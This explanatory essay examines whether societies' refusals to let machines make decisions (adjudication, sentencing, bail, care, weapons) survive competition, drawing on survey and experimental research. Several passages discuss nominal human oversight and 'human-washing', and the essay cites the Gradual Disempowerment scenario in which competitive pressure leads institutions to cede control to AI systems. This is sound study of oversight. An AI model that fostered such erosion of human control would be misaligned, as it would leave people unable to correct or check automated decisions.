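# Decisions societies refuse to hand to machines, and whether the refusals survive competition

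## What it means to refuse a machine a decision

In the United States, administrative law judges, adjudicators and hearing officers rule on claims about government programmes, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a disability benefit. Much of the work consists of reading files, applying rules and writing reasons, so it is an obvious candidate for automation. Many Americans would object to automating it, for reasons beyond the risk of error. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard measured how far people think using AI in an occupation is wrong whatever its benefits. Adjudicators scored 5.62 on their scale of 1 to 7, according to figures reproduced in the economist Alvin Roth's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

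A refusal here means a norm, rule or law that keeps a decision with humans, or keeps a thing off the market, even when giving way would bring some advantage. Some refusals concern machines in courts, care, intimate life and war. Others are much older and limit trade or weapons. The proposal that humans should stay in control of AI is also a refusal, on a far larger scale. Like the others, it is hard to maintain because somebody usually stands to gain by breaking it.

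### Repugnance as a constraint

Economists came to this subject through markets. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, began by asking why Californian restaurants cannot serve horse. Voters approved the ban in 1998 by 60 to 40 per cent. It covers human consumption and apparently still allows people to sell horsemeat as pet food. It has nothing to do with hygiene or humane slaughter. Roth's explanation is that many Californians find it repugnant for anyone else to eat horse, as well as declining to eat it themselves.

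Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, call a transaction repugnant when some people would like to engage in it and others think no one should be allowed to, even though the objectors may suffer no easily measurable harm. Roth distinguishes repugnance from disgust, according to Stanford's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* (2026), an account of his recent book. For example, someone can find a food disgusting and not mind that the neighbours eat it.

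The concept needs some adjustment to fit machine decisions. In Roth's transactions, both parties are willing and the objector is a third party. A person who confides in a companion chatbot (an AI system used for friendship, romance or sexual conversation) matches that pattern well. The pattern fits poorly when a benefits agency chooses a machine sold by a vendor and the claimant has to live with the ruling. In that case, the person most affected may object, as well as bystanders. Both kinds of objection still rest on the judgement that the practice is wrong in itself, so that others should not engage in it even if they are willing.

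Roth described such distaste as a constraint on markets "every bit as real" as those of technology, incentives and efficiency. When he and his colleagues designed a procedure for assigning children to Boston's public schools, one version would in effect have let two families trade the priority that each had at an older sibling's school. Boston rejected that version, even though both families would have gained, because sibling priority seemed the wrong sort of thing to trade. Roth also compared the laws against kidney sales to an engineering problem. Transplants from pigs would end the shortage of kidneys, but nobody expects them to arrive sooner because they would be useful, and he thought the laws might prove just as slow to change. He observed that economists often respond to repugnance as if a clear enough argument about the gains from trade would overcome it.

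Roth's approach takes moral attitudes as given and works around them. In *Economic accounts for repugnance*, Cserne contrasts it with the work of scholars who look for good reasons behind the attitudes and of others who try to explain them away. Roth's approach has an advantage in judging whether a refusal will survive, because good reasons don't guarantee that a refusal lasts, and a badly reasoned one may last for centuries. But it requires some suspicion about motives. Roth acknowledged that interested parties use repugnance strategically, and gave as a possible example the insurance companies that oppose a trade in the life insurance policies of the old and the dying.

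Unlike a missing technology, which stops everybody, repugnance stops only the people who share it or whom a law can reach. This difference is important under competition because anyone else can take the gains.

### Performance, principle, and the difference between advice and decision

People may oppose a machine adjudicator because they find the idea repugnant, or only because present systems make too many mistakes. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises Friis and Riley's distinction between two kinds of objection. A performance-based objection concerns shortcomings in the technology's present accuracy, reliability, cost or speed, and should fade as the technology improves. A principle-based objection remains even when the machine is assumed to be better and cheaper than a human.

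To tell them apart, Friis and Riley had people rate each occupation twice, first with AI as it is now and then with an imagined AI that outperforms human workers at lower cost. They count opposition that persists in the second rating as principled. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* uses a similar test, asking opponents of AI whether they would keep their view if the technology proved beneficial. Chan and Kurtis (2026) describe a finer measure in their trial registration, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*. They ask people how large an improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost they would require before accepting that an AI system should decide. People who name a figure, however high, would drop their objection if AI improved that much, while those who would accept no figure object on principle.

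All these tests depend on respondents accepting the premise that the machine is better. Someone who doubts that any machine could weigh testimony properly may reject even an adjudicator described as superior, and so appear to object on principle when they are still worried about performance.

The reasons people give can be just as hard to sort. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) traces moral anger at automated decisions partly to the machine's lack of understanding of goodness, fairness or justice, and partly to how easily the people who run it can shed guilt by placing the moral burden on the program. It adds that conscience motivates people, who think longer and more deeply about a choice when they know others may judge them for it. This last reason is largely about performance, since it would lose its force against a machine that examined each case with equal care. The complaint about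 guilt would still apply, because the claimant would face an institution in which nobody feels answerable for the ruling, however accurate it is.

Much also depends on what the machine does. Friis and Riley distinguish automation, in which AI replaces the worker, from augmentation, in which it helps. A person who would never accept a machine as adjudicator might welcome one that summarises the file or suggests a ruling. Requiring a human to sign the decision keeps the two apart on paper, but the machine's role can grow in practice without any change in the rules. An official who reads the file and forms a view before consulting the machine is taking advice, but if the same official receives eighty suggested rulings a day and can approve each with a click, the machine is deciding most of them.

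### Where the pressure comes from

Competitive pressure is the loss suffered by those who keep refusing to hand a decision to a machine when their rivals do not. Much of this pressure comes from the lower cost of using machines, and even an organisation without rivals can be tempted by the savings. A benefits agency cannot go bankrupt, but every hearing before a human uses money it could spend elsewhere.

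Competition threatens firms that resist the temptation to hand decisions to machines. Shleifer (2004) explains how in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* He assumes that a firm's owner values ethical conduct and, as with most goods, will pay for more of it when he is richer. Suppose two firms charge $110 to process an insurance claim, at a cost of $100 in human labour. One installs a machine that does the work for $60 and cuts its price to $90. If the other matches the price and keeps its human staff, it loses $10 on every claim. Its owner is no greedier than before, but because he is poorer, he either drops his objection to the machine or leaves the business.

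Appeals to conscience therefore work best on firms with profits to spare, and Shleifer thought they could rarely withstand competition elsewhere. He expected little more of governments that fight cost-cutting rivals, especially where enforcement is weak. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct, through both law and private choice.

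Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the pessimistic half of this argument to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to those that cede control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They expect similar pressures in government, culture and even companionship, with those who resist eventually giving way to those who do not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, with nobody challenging the systems along the way. The objection is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues base their forecast on incentives, and incentives alone do not determine how often people resist them. The history of other refusals is directly relevant to that question.

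A national law can remove the competitive disadvantage of being scrupulous, because it binds every competing firm in the country. Rival states have no such authority above them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could leave governments effectively unable to stop relying on automated systems in defence, because once armed forces depend on AI, removing it would endanger the nation. A treaty can partly substitute for a law, but each party must trust or verify that the others comply.

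Users who want the product exert a different kind of pressure. In The New Bazaar's *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), Roth asks why drugs are easy to buy and hitmen are hard to hire, although American law punishes both trades severely. He attributes the difference to demand. Nobody wants to be murdered, but drug users want the drug, so neither buyer nor seller has a reason to call the police. Shleifer noticed the same thing about bribes that lower a firm's taxes. By this reasoning, a ban on companion chatbots would be hard to enforce because users would be unlikely to complain, whereas thousands of disappointed claimants could report breaches of a ban on machine adjudicators.

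### Four outcomes

Under pressure of this kind, a refusal may hold, hold in form only, relocate or dissolve.

A refusal holds when humans go on making the decision, or the good or service stays off the market, even though the alternative exists and would be profitable. A few breaches do not refute this. Roth regards contract killing as pretty much abolished, though he concedes that some still occurs. A low rate of violation is evidence that a refusal holds, and better evidence if it does not depend on harsh penalties. *Forbidden Transactions and Black Markets* presents a model in which even mild punishment can extinguish a market that enough people find sufficiently repugnant. In the model, other markets become exponentially harder to extinguish the larger they grow and the longer they survive. If the model is right, a refusal is at a serious disadvantage when nobody enforces it until the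 practice has spread.

A refusal that holds in form only is harder to detect, because the official record looks the same as when the refusal holds in practice. A human formally has the decision but in practice approves what the machine proposes, which is known here as nominal oversight. It is called human-washing when an institution uses it to make a machine's decision look legitimate. Useful evidence includes how long an official spends on each case, whether the official sees the underlying file, and what happens to officials who often disagree with the machine. The rate of disagreement alone proves little, since a reviewer may rarely disagree because the machine is rarely wrong. Cases in which the machine is known to be wrong are much better evidence, because a reviewer who approves those too is not exercising judgement. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that oversight will tend to become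 nominal anyway, as AI comes to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. A ban on trade can also hold in form only, when the law remains in force but sales continue on a black market.

A refusal relocates when the practice moves to a place or supplier where it is allowed. The society that refused it may still buy the result. Roth and Wang warn that outlawing a market may be especially ineffective when the same market operates legally in another accessible jurisdiction. Establishing relocation requires evidence such as customers who travel, work sent abroad, or imports that grow after the ban. A difference between two countries' laws is not enough, because it may reflect only a difference of opinion. For an adjudicating agency, the equivalent of relocation would be a contractor whose software settles claims before they reach a hearing.

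Dissolution means that the objection itself disappears. Repeal of a law is good evidence of this but not sufficient, because courts and legislatures can move ahead of public opinion. Roth cites the Massachusetts court decision that ended the state's ban on gay marriage quite suddenly, while the political battles continued. Better evidence is that people stop punishing or even criticising those who engage in the practice. In the working-paper version of his essay, Roth (2006) judged that such change "can be quite slow". Attitudes can also change in the other direction, as when slavery became repugnant after long acceptance. If people opposed machine adjudicators only because the machines performed badly, and accept them once they perform well, this should not count as dissolution, because the objection was never one of principle.

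A refusal may pass through several of these outcomes, so any judgment about whether it has survived should specify a date. A rule can hold for decades while the machine is expensive, remain only on paper for a few years after the machine becomes cheap, and then disappear.

### Refusals that cost nothing

Many refusals have never faced any pressure, so their survival is weak evidence that they are strong. Suppose an office has never let a machine decide a claim. If no machine could do the work, the office would have the same record whether or not its officials held a firm principle. But suppose a capable machine has been available for ten years at half the cost, and that an office with a firm principle would have had a 90% chance of holding out that long, while an office without one would have had a 10% chance. The same record would then be nine times as likely from an office with a firm principle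 as from one without.

The party that refuses must also be the one that bears the loss. On Shleifer's account, a rich firm that keeps its human staff shows what it will do while it can afford to, which is a poor guide to what it will do when its profit margin disappears. People who give their opinions in a survey give up even less. Roth and Wang caution that such answers may capture sentiment well and yet fail to predict a referendum, because rival campaigns would frame the issue in their own ways. Chan and Kurtis try to address this weakness by adding a donation task with real money, but the sums in an experiment are small compared with what a firm or an army would forgo.

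Failures need to be interpreted just as carefully. A refusal that collapsed when a government believed the country's survival was at stake may still hold when abandoning it would only cut the cost of a hearing by ten per cent.

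## What surveys and experiments find across occupations and decisions

Friis and Riley's score for adjudicators comes from their survey about 940 occupations, released as a working paper in October 2025. They recruited 2,357 American adults whose age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation matched the national mix. Each person rated ten random occupations, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

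*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Participants read an occupation's official title and description, then said whether AI should help workers with the core tasks and whether it should take over those tasks entirely. They answered both questions twice, once for present AI and once for the imagined AI that is better and cheaper.

A majority of respondents supported automating 30.0% of the occupations with current AI (95% confidence interval 27.1% to 33.0%) and 58.3% with the imagined AI (55.1% to 61.5%). About 94% favoured using even current AI as an assistant, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by SUFE, a Shanghai university.

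Friis and Riley measured moral repugnance separately, with seven statements, including one that machines should never do the job, however far AI advances, and one about feeling betrayed on discovering that AI was doing it. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 and calculated a 95% confidence interval around each occupation's mean. They classed the use of AI in an occupation as morally repugnant if the whole interval lay above the midpoint of 4.0, permissible if it lay wholly below, and ambivalent if it included 4.0. By this measure, using AI was morally repugnant in about 12% of occupations.

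The ten scores in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* run from 5.91 for clergy to 2.17 for file clerks. Childcare workers (5.86) and marriage and family therapists (5.64) rank just above adjudicators, and athletes (5.52) just below. Search marketing strategists (2.31) are near the bottom. The high score for athletes suggests that people have different reasons for wanting a job to stay human. A machine can already outrun any sprinter without wronging anyone, but spectators come to watch people run.

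The 12% depends partly on the size of the survey. Suppose the ratings of an occupation have a standard deviation of 1.7. With 25 raters, the confidence interval is about 0.67 on either side of the mean, so an occupation that averages 4.4 counts as ambivalent. With 100 raters, the interval would shrink to 0.33 on either side, and the same average would count as repugnant. A larger survey would therefore probably classify more occupations as repugnant and more as permissible.

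### How much of the resistance concerns performance

Friis and Riley infer from the rise in support that "most resistance is contingent on perceived capability", in a passage that the Harvard Business School AI Institute quotes. Their figures do not quite support this. At first, 70.0% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. With a better and cheaper machine, that share fell by 28.3 percentage points, or about two fifths, to 41.7%. If the repugnant 12% all belong to this remainder, they make up about a sixth of the original 70%. In about another two fifths of the original 70%, a better machine still lacked majority support, even though most people did not find the idea clearly repugnant.

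This middle group seems to include nuclear reactor operators, sports doctors and bakers, judging by SUFE's examples. Some respondents may not have believed that a machine could run a reactor better than its operators do. That explanation is less plausible for bakers. People who object because bakers would lose their living have more reason to object as the machine gets better and cheaper, and they need not think machine-made bread is wrong in itself.

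The claim fails for occupations but could still be true of opinions. If support for automating one job rises from 45% to 55%, the job crosses the line although only a tenth of respondents changed sides. If support for automating another rises from 10% to 45%, that job stays below the line although more than a third did. Testing the claim for opinions would require counting the individual objections that disappeared.

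*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to such a count, and its results point the other way. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their view even if it proved beneficial. Their attitudes to AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companionship also tended to go together, as if they came from one general stance. Part of the disagreement with Friis and Riley probably comes from the choice of cases, since these four uses are all contested and leave out jobs such as file clerk. The wording of the question may also matter, because people asked outright whether evidence would change their minds may want to appear firm. The stance is also recent. The same researchers analysed 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found the sharpest rise in moralised coverage of AI within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

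Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson tested preferences more indirectly, by asking 9,000 people to choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs* reports that participants still leaned towards humans after the researchers controlled for performance, but by only 4.3 percentage points on bank loans. Participants who already thought algorithms were better at the task chose the algorithm 54% of the time, compared with 41% among those who thought humans were better. For loans, at least, beliefs about competence appear to matter more than a preference for humans as such.

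### What people object to in a machine

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies of decisions on which lives depend. In most of them, participants from the United States and Canada rated how permissible it was for a human or a computer to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one story, an operation could save a child hit by a car from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. Participants found it less permissible for a computer to decide than for a doctor, both when the operation failed and the child died (1.91 against 2.81) and when it succeeded (2.71 against 3.43). Bigman and Gray found similar gaps for driving, parole and drone strikes.

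Bigman and Gray traced the objection partly to a belief that machines lack a mind, meaning the capacity to think and to feel. Differences in perceived mind statistically accounted for much of the gap between human and computer. When a computer had an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions, participants rated it as more capable of feeling, but barely more permissible as a decision-maker than one with a flat voice (2.43 against 2.29, a difference that chance could explain). Bigman and Gray suspected that the emotional machine also unnerved people. The link between perceived mind and permissibility remains a correlation, and making machines seem more human may not make people accept them.

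Expertise had a clearer effect when participants compared the doctor and the computer directly. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. The other 28% chose a doctor who would fail five times as often, so they are the most likely to object on principle. But when separate groups each judged a single decision-maker, the higher success rate made no reliable difference, and the average doctor scored slightly above the expert computer, 2.94 to 2.63. Voters and patients seldom see the two records side by side, so objections based on poor performance could last for many years after the performance improves.

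Bigman and Gray also offered a third option, in which the doctor decides after hearing the computer's recommendation. Of 100 participants, 64 chose it, 32 wanted the doctor alone and only 4 wanted the computer alone. This fits the near-universal support for AI assistance that Friis and Riley found. Participants presumably imagined a doctor who weighs the advice, so we can learn little from their answers about how they would view one who approves whatever the computer suggests. People can also resist AI that only gives advice. Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people distrust moral advisers that reason in a utilitarian way, by adding up benefits and harms, and expect artificial advisers to reason this way (University of Kent, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*).

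*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) offers the widest comparison of particular uses, as opposed to whole occupations. Each of 589 Americans considered a random 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI. Participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and liable to reduce accountability. Then they rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. A selection of the results shows that people can object to equally unpopular uses for different reasons.

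| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |
| A robot that cares for children | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 11% | 78% | 47% |
| A romantic relationship with a robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% | 12% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
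| Deciding eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 11% | 14% | 29% |

The figure for government benefits shows surprisingly mild opposition, given that Friis and Riley's respondents put adjudicators, who often rule on benefits claims, among the most protected occupations. But the words "judge" and "hearing" suggest a person who listens, while "eligibility" suggests paperwork. The scales and samples differ too, but an agency that automated this work would probably meet less opposition if it described the work as determining eligibility.

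Together the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%, so people consider more than those two qualities. Some of the predictive power may be circular, because a person who already dislikes a use will attribute bad qualities to it. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by averaging the perceptions of people who found a use acceptable with those of people who did not, and the qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation.

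Their equation for uses by organisations also allows a rough test of how far better performance could go, with each quality entered as a share between 0 and 1:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

For hiring without human review, the equation gives 2.72, almost exactly the observed score. If nobody saw any risk in it and everybody saw a benefit, the predicted score would rise by 1.6 points to 4.35, just above neutral. That would still be 2.6 points lower than if nobody associated it with dishonesty, unnaturalness or lost accountability. This is an extrapolation from correlations, and the weight on benefit is not statistically significant for organisations. On the same assumptions, the equation for personal uses, where benefit counts for much more, implies that a robot nanny would score about 5.2. There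 is good reason to doubt this, because Friis and Riley's respondents ranked childcare workers so near the top. Perhaps people who find something unnatural will not see it as beneficial, whatever it achieves.

Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI judged it more acceptable, even when organisations used it in ways those people may not have chosen. If experience causes acceptance, each new use could reduce resistance to the next. But people who like AI also seek it out, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

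### When the choice is one's own

In nearly all of this research, people judge who should decide in somebody else's case, but Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a decision of their own. Across two experiments, 5,639 participants faced a choice between two real donations. By default, $5 would go towards a mosquito net for one child. If they intervened, $7 would instead buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, each participant could hand the decision over, some to an AI and others to another participant. Those who did would never learn the result.

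In two experiments, more people delegated to an AI than to a human, contrary to the usual account of aversion to machines. In the first, with 800 participants who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a human. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a human. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was.

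Hüholt and Szech think that delegating to the AI was an easier way to escape responsibility. In the second experiment, they made the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others. Delegation to the AI was higher when the donation was real (29.7% against 25.9%), while delegation to a human was lower (15.9% against 20.7%). The researchers had not expected the drop for humans, and their explanation accounts only for the rise for the AI. All participants also rated how capable AI was of making such decisions. Those who could delegate to the AI gave higher ratings when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5 against 2.63), but the ratings did not differ among those who could delegate only to a human. The effect is small, but it suggests that people rate a machine more highly when a high rating would help them justify using it. This fits the reasons that participants gave in the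 first experiment, where 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, although they had no evidence that it would.

If this is right, people can stop objecting to a machine's performance even if it hasn't improved. An official who finds cases painful to decide has a motive to believe that an available machine decides them well. Hüholt and Szech cite earlier work in which onlookers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. The public may therefore want a human to decide when the official would rather not, and oversight becomes nominal in that situation.

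The result has limits, since more than 70% of participants kept the decision when they could have given it to the AI. The human alternative to the AI was a random stranger with no special competence, whereas a real official could turn to a colleague or a superior. Both charities were excellent, so delegating carried little risk of a terrible outcome. The experiments show that aversion to machines can reverse when people decide for themselves, but they do not establish whether a judge or a surgeon would behave the same way.

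### Putting a price on refusal

People can state a refusal in a survey without having to give anything up for it. Suppose a woman says that only a human should rule on her claim for disability benefit. If the agency then offers her a machine's ruling tomorrow or a hearing before a human in ten months, she can keep to her view only by waiting ten months for the money. Even that choice would reveal only what she wants for herself. Repugnance concerns what other people may do, so the best evidence for it is what someone will give up to stop them.

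Saying in a survey that they accept automation also commits respondents to nothing. Riley warned in SUFE's article that people may become less comfortable with automation "when it actually starts happening", since more will be at stake. The survey did not ask whether respondents would accept the automation of their own jobs. It may therefore overstate both how much automation Americans would tolerate (the 58%) and how firmly they would defend the clergy (the 12%).

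Some people say they already decline to use AI for certain tasks, even though it is available and would save them time. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI. One academic would let it pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because the result would no longer be her own contribution. A marketer used it for infographics but not for pictures of products on sale, for the sake of trust. These distinctions are between tasks within one job, so a survey of whole occupations cannot detect them.

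Chan and Kurtis have designed an experiment to measure how firmly people refuse to hand decisions to AI. They planned to assign about 1,500 Americans to consider either autonomous weapons or AI judges, and either a fully autonomous system or one with a human who authorises or can override each decision. Participants first choose between the human status quo and an AI system with equal results. The researchers then offer an AI that is better by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and, for those who still refuse, by up to 100%. The smallest improvement a person accepts is that person's switching point. Participants make these choices separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. Someone who rejects every offer on one dimension is a never-switcher on that dimension, and someone who rejects every offer on all three is a never-switcher in the strict sense. Participants also say how much worse the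 AI could be in one respect in return for an improvement in another. The answers could show, for instance, whether people who would accept an AI judge for the sake of fairness would refuse one that only saved money.

The donation task comes last. The researchers have committed $100 to an organisation that opposes AI in the relevant field: Stop Killer Robots for weapons, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law for judges. Participants can let a computer adjust the sum at random or adjust it themselves. Leaving it unchanged earns a bonus of $0.75, raising or lowering it by $50 earns $0.50, and doubling or cancelling it earns nothing. Someone strongly opposed to AI judges can therefore give up $0.75 to send the Lawyers' Committee another $100.

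This task has the right form, because participants pay to influence what others do. But the researchers will carry out the choice of only one randomly drawn participant. With 1,500 participants, the expected cost of doubling the donation is 75 cents divided by 1,500, or a twentieth of a cent. The task will therefore separate those who care a little from those who do not care at all, but it cannot measure how much anyone would sacrifice. A participant who cares only about the bonus should leave the sum unchanged, and so will look the same as one who thinks $100 is about right. On the question of judges, some participants may also give because they support civil rights, whatever they think of AI.

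Chan and Kurtis scheduled the fieldwork for the second half of May 2026. Their registration, last updated that month, listed the trial as in development, and they appear not to have published any results by early December.

Even a precise measure of public resolve would leave out the organisations that decide whether to use the machines. Eriksson and colleagues' respondents rated AI hiring without human review much less acceptable than AI decisions on government benefits (2.73 against 3.59). Yet they reported more experience of AI hiring (2.31 against 1.81 on a scale of 1 to 5). Employers, rather than the applicants who object, choose whether to use AI in hiring, and an employer who refuses must pay people to read the applications.

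## Courts: sentencing, bail and arbitration

Courts face less of this pressure than employers do, because a criminal court that keeps human judges doesn't lose cases to a cheaper court. Backlogs still give courts a reason to want the savings from automation, and civil courts compete with private arbitrators. Courts also depend heavily on appearing fair, which is partly why people obey their rulings. If using a machine damaged that reputation, a court could have a selfish reason to refuse it, whatever its principles.

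### The fairness gap

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) measured how much less fair a court would seem if a machine made its decisions. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories about John Smith. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, and the terms of sale send him to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he faces five to fifteen years for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he robbed her. He loses each time, getting no refund, no bail and the maximum sentence.

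The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. When the algorithm held a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart that showed how much each factor mattered. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

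On average, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the rating by 0.30 points. The gap did not differ reliably between the refund, the bail decision and the sentence, even though ten years of a man's life depended on an assessment of his character in the sentencing case. In a second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing and an interpretable decision again added about 0.3 points each.

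The two improvements together almost exactly equal the gap, and participants in the second experiment rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. But human judges can also hold hearings and explain themselves. In the same experiment, a hearing raised the human's fairness rating by 0.36 points and the algorithm's by 0.23, a difference that chance could explain, so the gap between a human and a machine following the same procedure did not shrink. Offsetting closes the gap mainly where the human alternative is poor, for instance where an official decides without a hearing and gives no intelligible reasons.

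Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. Beliefs about accuracy statistically accounted for 29.3% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, about understanding for 12.0%, and about John feeling able to make his case for 2.0%. More than half of the gap therefore appears to concern performance, and should close if people come to believe that machines judge well. The four beliefs don't explain the remaining 30% or so, which could partly reflect an objection of principle.

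But such beliefs may be hard to change. Participants had just read that the algorithm predicted risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", and they still rated it as less accurate than the human. People who dislike the idea of a machine judge may also rate it as less accurate because of that dislike, just as Hüholt and Szech's participants seemed to think better of a machine when they had a use for it. The statistical analysis has to assume that dislike does not affect the accuracy ratings.

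### A human with the last word

Courts that buy software usually keep a human judge. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments that described sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions to 7,651 participants. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority. The experiments also varied whether the human reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, according to a seminar abstract by Hermstrüwer (2026) with the same title.

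Participants again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human. Giving a human the final authority eliminated the gap, even when that human gave the case minimal scrutiny. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer reports that Black participants in general found the mixed procedure substantially less fair than White participants did.

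One explanation is that a human judge reassures only people who trust human judges. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, cite survey data in which 84% of Black adults believed that courts and police treat them less fairly than White people. In their own experiment with 1,800 participants, however, Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did, and thought them fairer. Distrust of judges might make people doubt the human who reviews the machine or welcome the machine as a check on the human, so it could explain either result. The 2026 experiments found the partial effect among Black liberals in particular, so political differences between the samples may also help explain why the results differ.

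Fine and colleagues also found that participants generally considered judges who relied on their own expertise more legitimate than judges who used AI. This is surprising if the gap closes once a human makes the final decision. The study's wording may have contributed to the result, because a contrast with "expertise" can make a judge who uses AI sound less expert. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated joint decisions much like human ones, but they had only 264 participants. If these were divided evenly among three groups, each group would have had 88, too few to detect a small penalty for using AI. The evidence that the gap closes completely therefore comes mainly from the two large experiments.

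Chen, Hermstrüwer and their colleagues warn that because the amount of scrutiny mattered so little, there is a greater risk of human-washing, even where the algorithm is flawed. Suppose a court hears 10,000 bail cases a year. Spending thirty minutes on each case takes a judge 5,000 hours, while spending two minutes approving a recommendation takes about 333. If the public considers both procedures equally fair, the court can save 93% of the judge's time without harming its reputation.

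This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A court can shorten its reviews a little with each budget cut and still sincerely describe every decision as a judge's own. Participants in the experiments knew how brief the review was, but the public seldom learns how long a judge spent on a file, so public opinion is unlikely to keep reviews from getting shorter.

### How judges use risk scores

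Judges have for years received machine-generated risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a trial court could use such a score at sentencing without violating the defendant's right to due process, as long as the score was not the deciding factor.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on these tools, most of it American. Most of the tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. Researchers usually measure a tool's accuracy by the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend than to one who does not. A coin toss would have an accuracy of 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Six pretrial tools had accuracies between 0.64 and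 0.73.

Comparisons of algorithms with judges give mixed results. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions with a more advanced algorithm. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They measured crime mainly as failure to appear in court. The judges in their data released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. But Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment itself made more errors than judges did and recommended unnecessary cash bail. A court could therefore do worse by following its current tool than by ignoring it, even if a better tool would improve on both approaches.

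Judges often override the scores. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the assessment followed it 70% of the time. That figure is a poor measure of the assessment's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision without it. Seeing the scores made no significant difference to how often judges released people who went on to offend or restrained people who would not have. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores influenced sentences less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely on the tools as a shortcut.

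When judges depart from an algorithm's recommendation, the effects on defendants are mixed. In Virginia, judges who did so tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 other judges and found that some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of misconduct.

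Judges still make their own decisions where risk scores are available, but the scores put them under little pressure. If Kleinberg and colleagues are roughly right, ignoring a good algorithm would do serious harm to defendants jailed unnecessarily and to victims of avoidable crimes. Judges who disregard the score lose neither income nor cases. The tools courts bought were also seldom good enough for ignoring them to do much harm.

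### Whether a machine would sentence better

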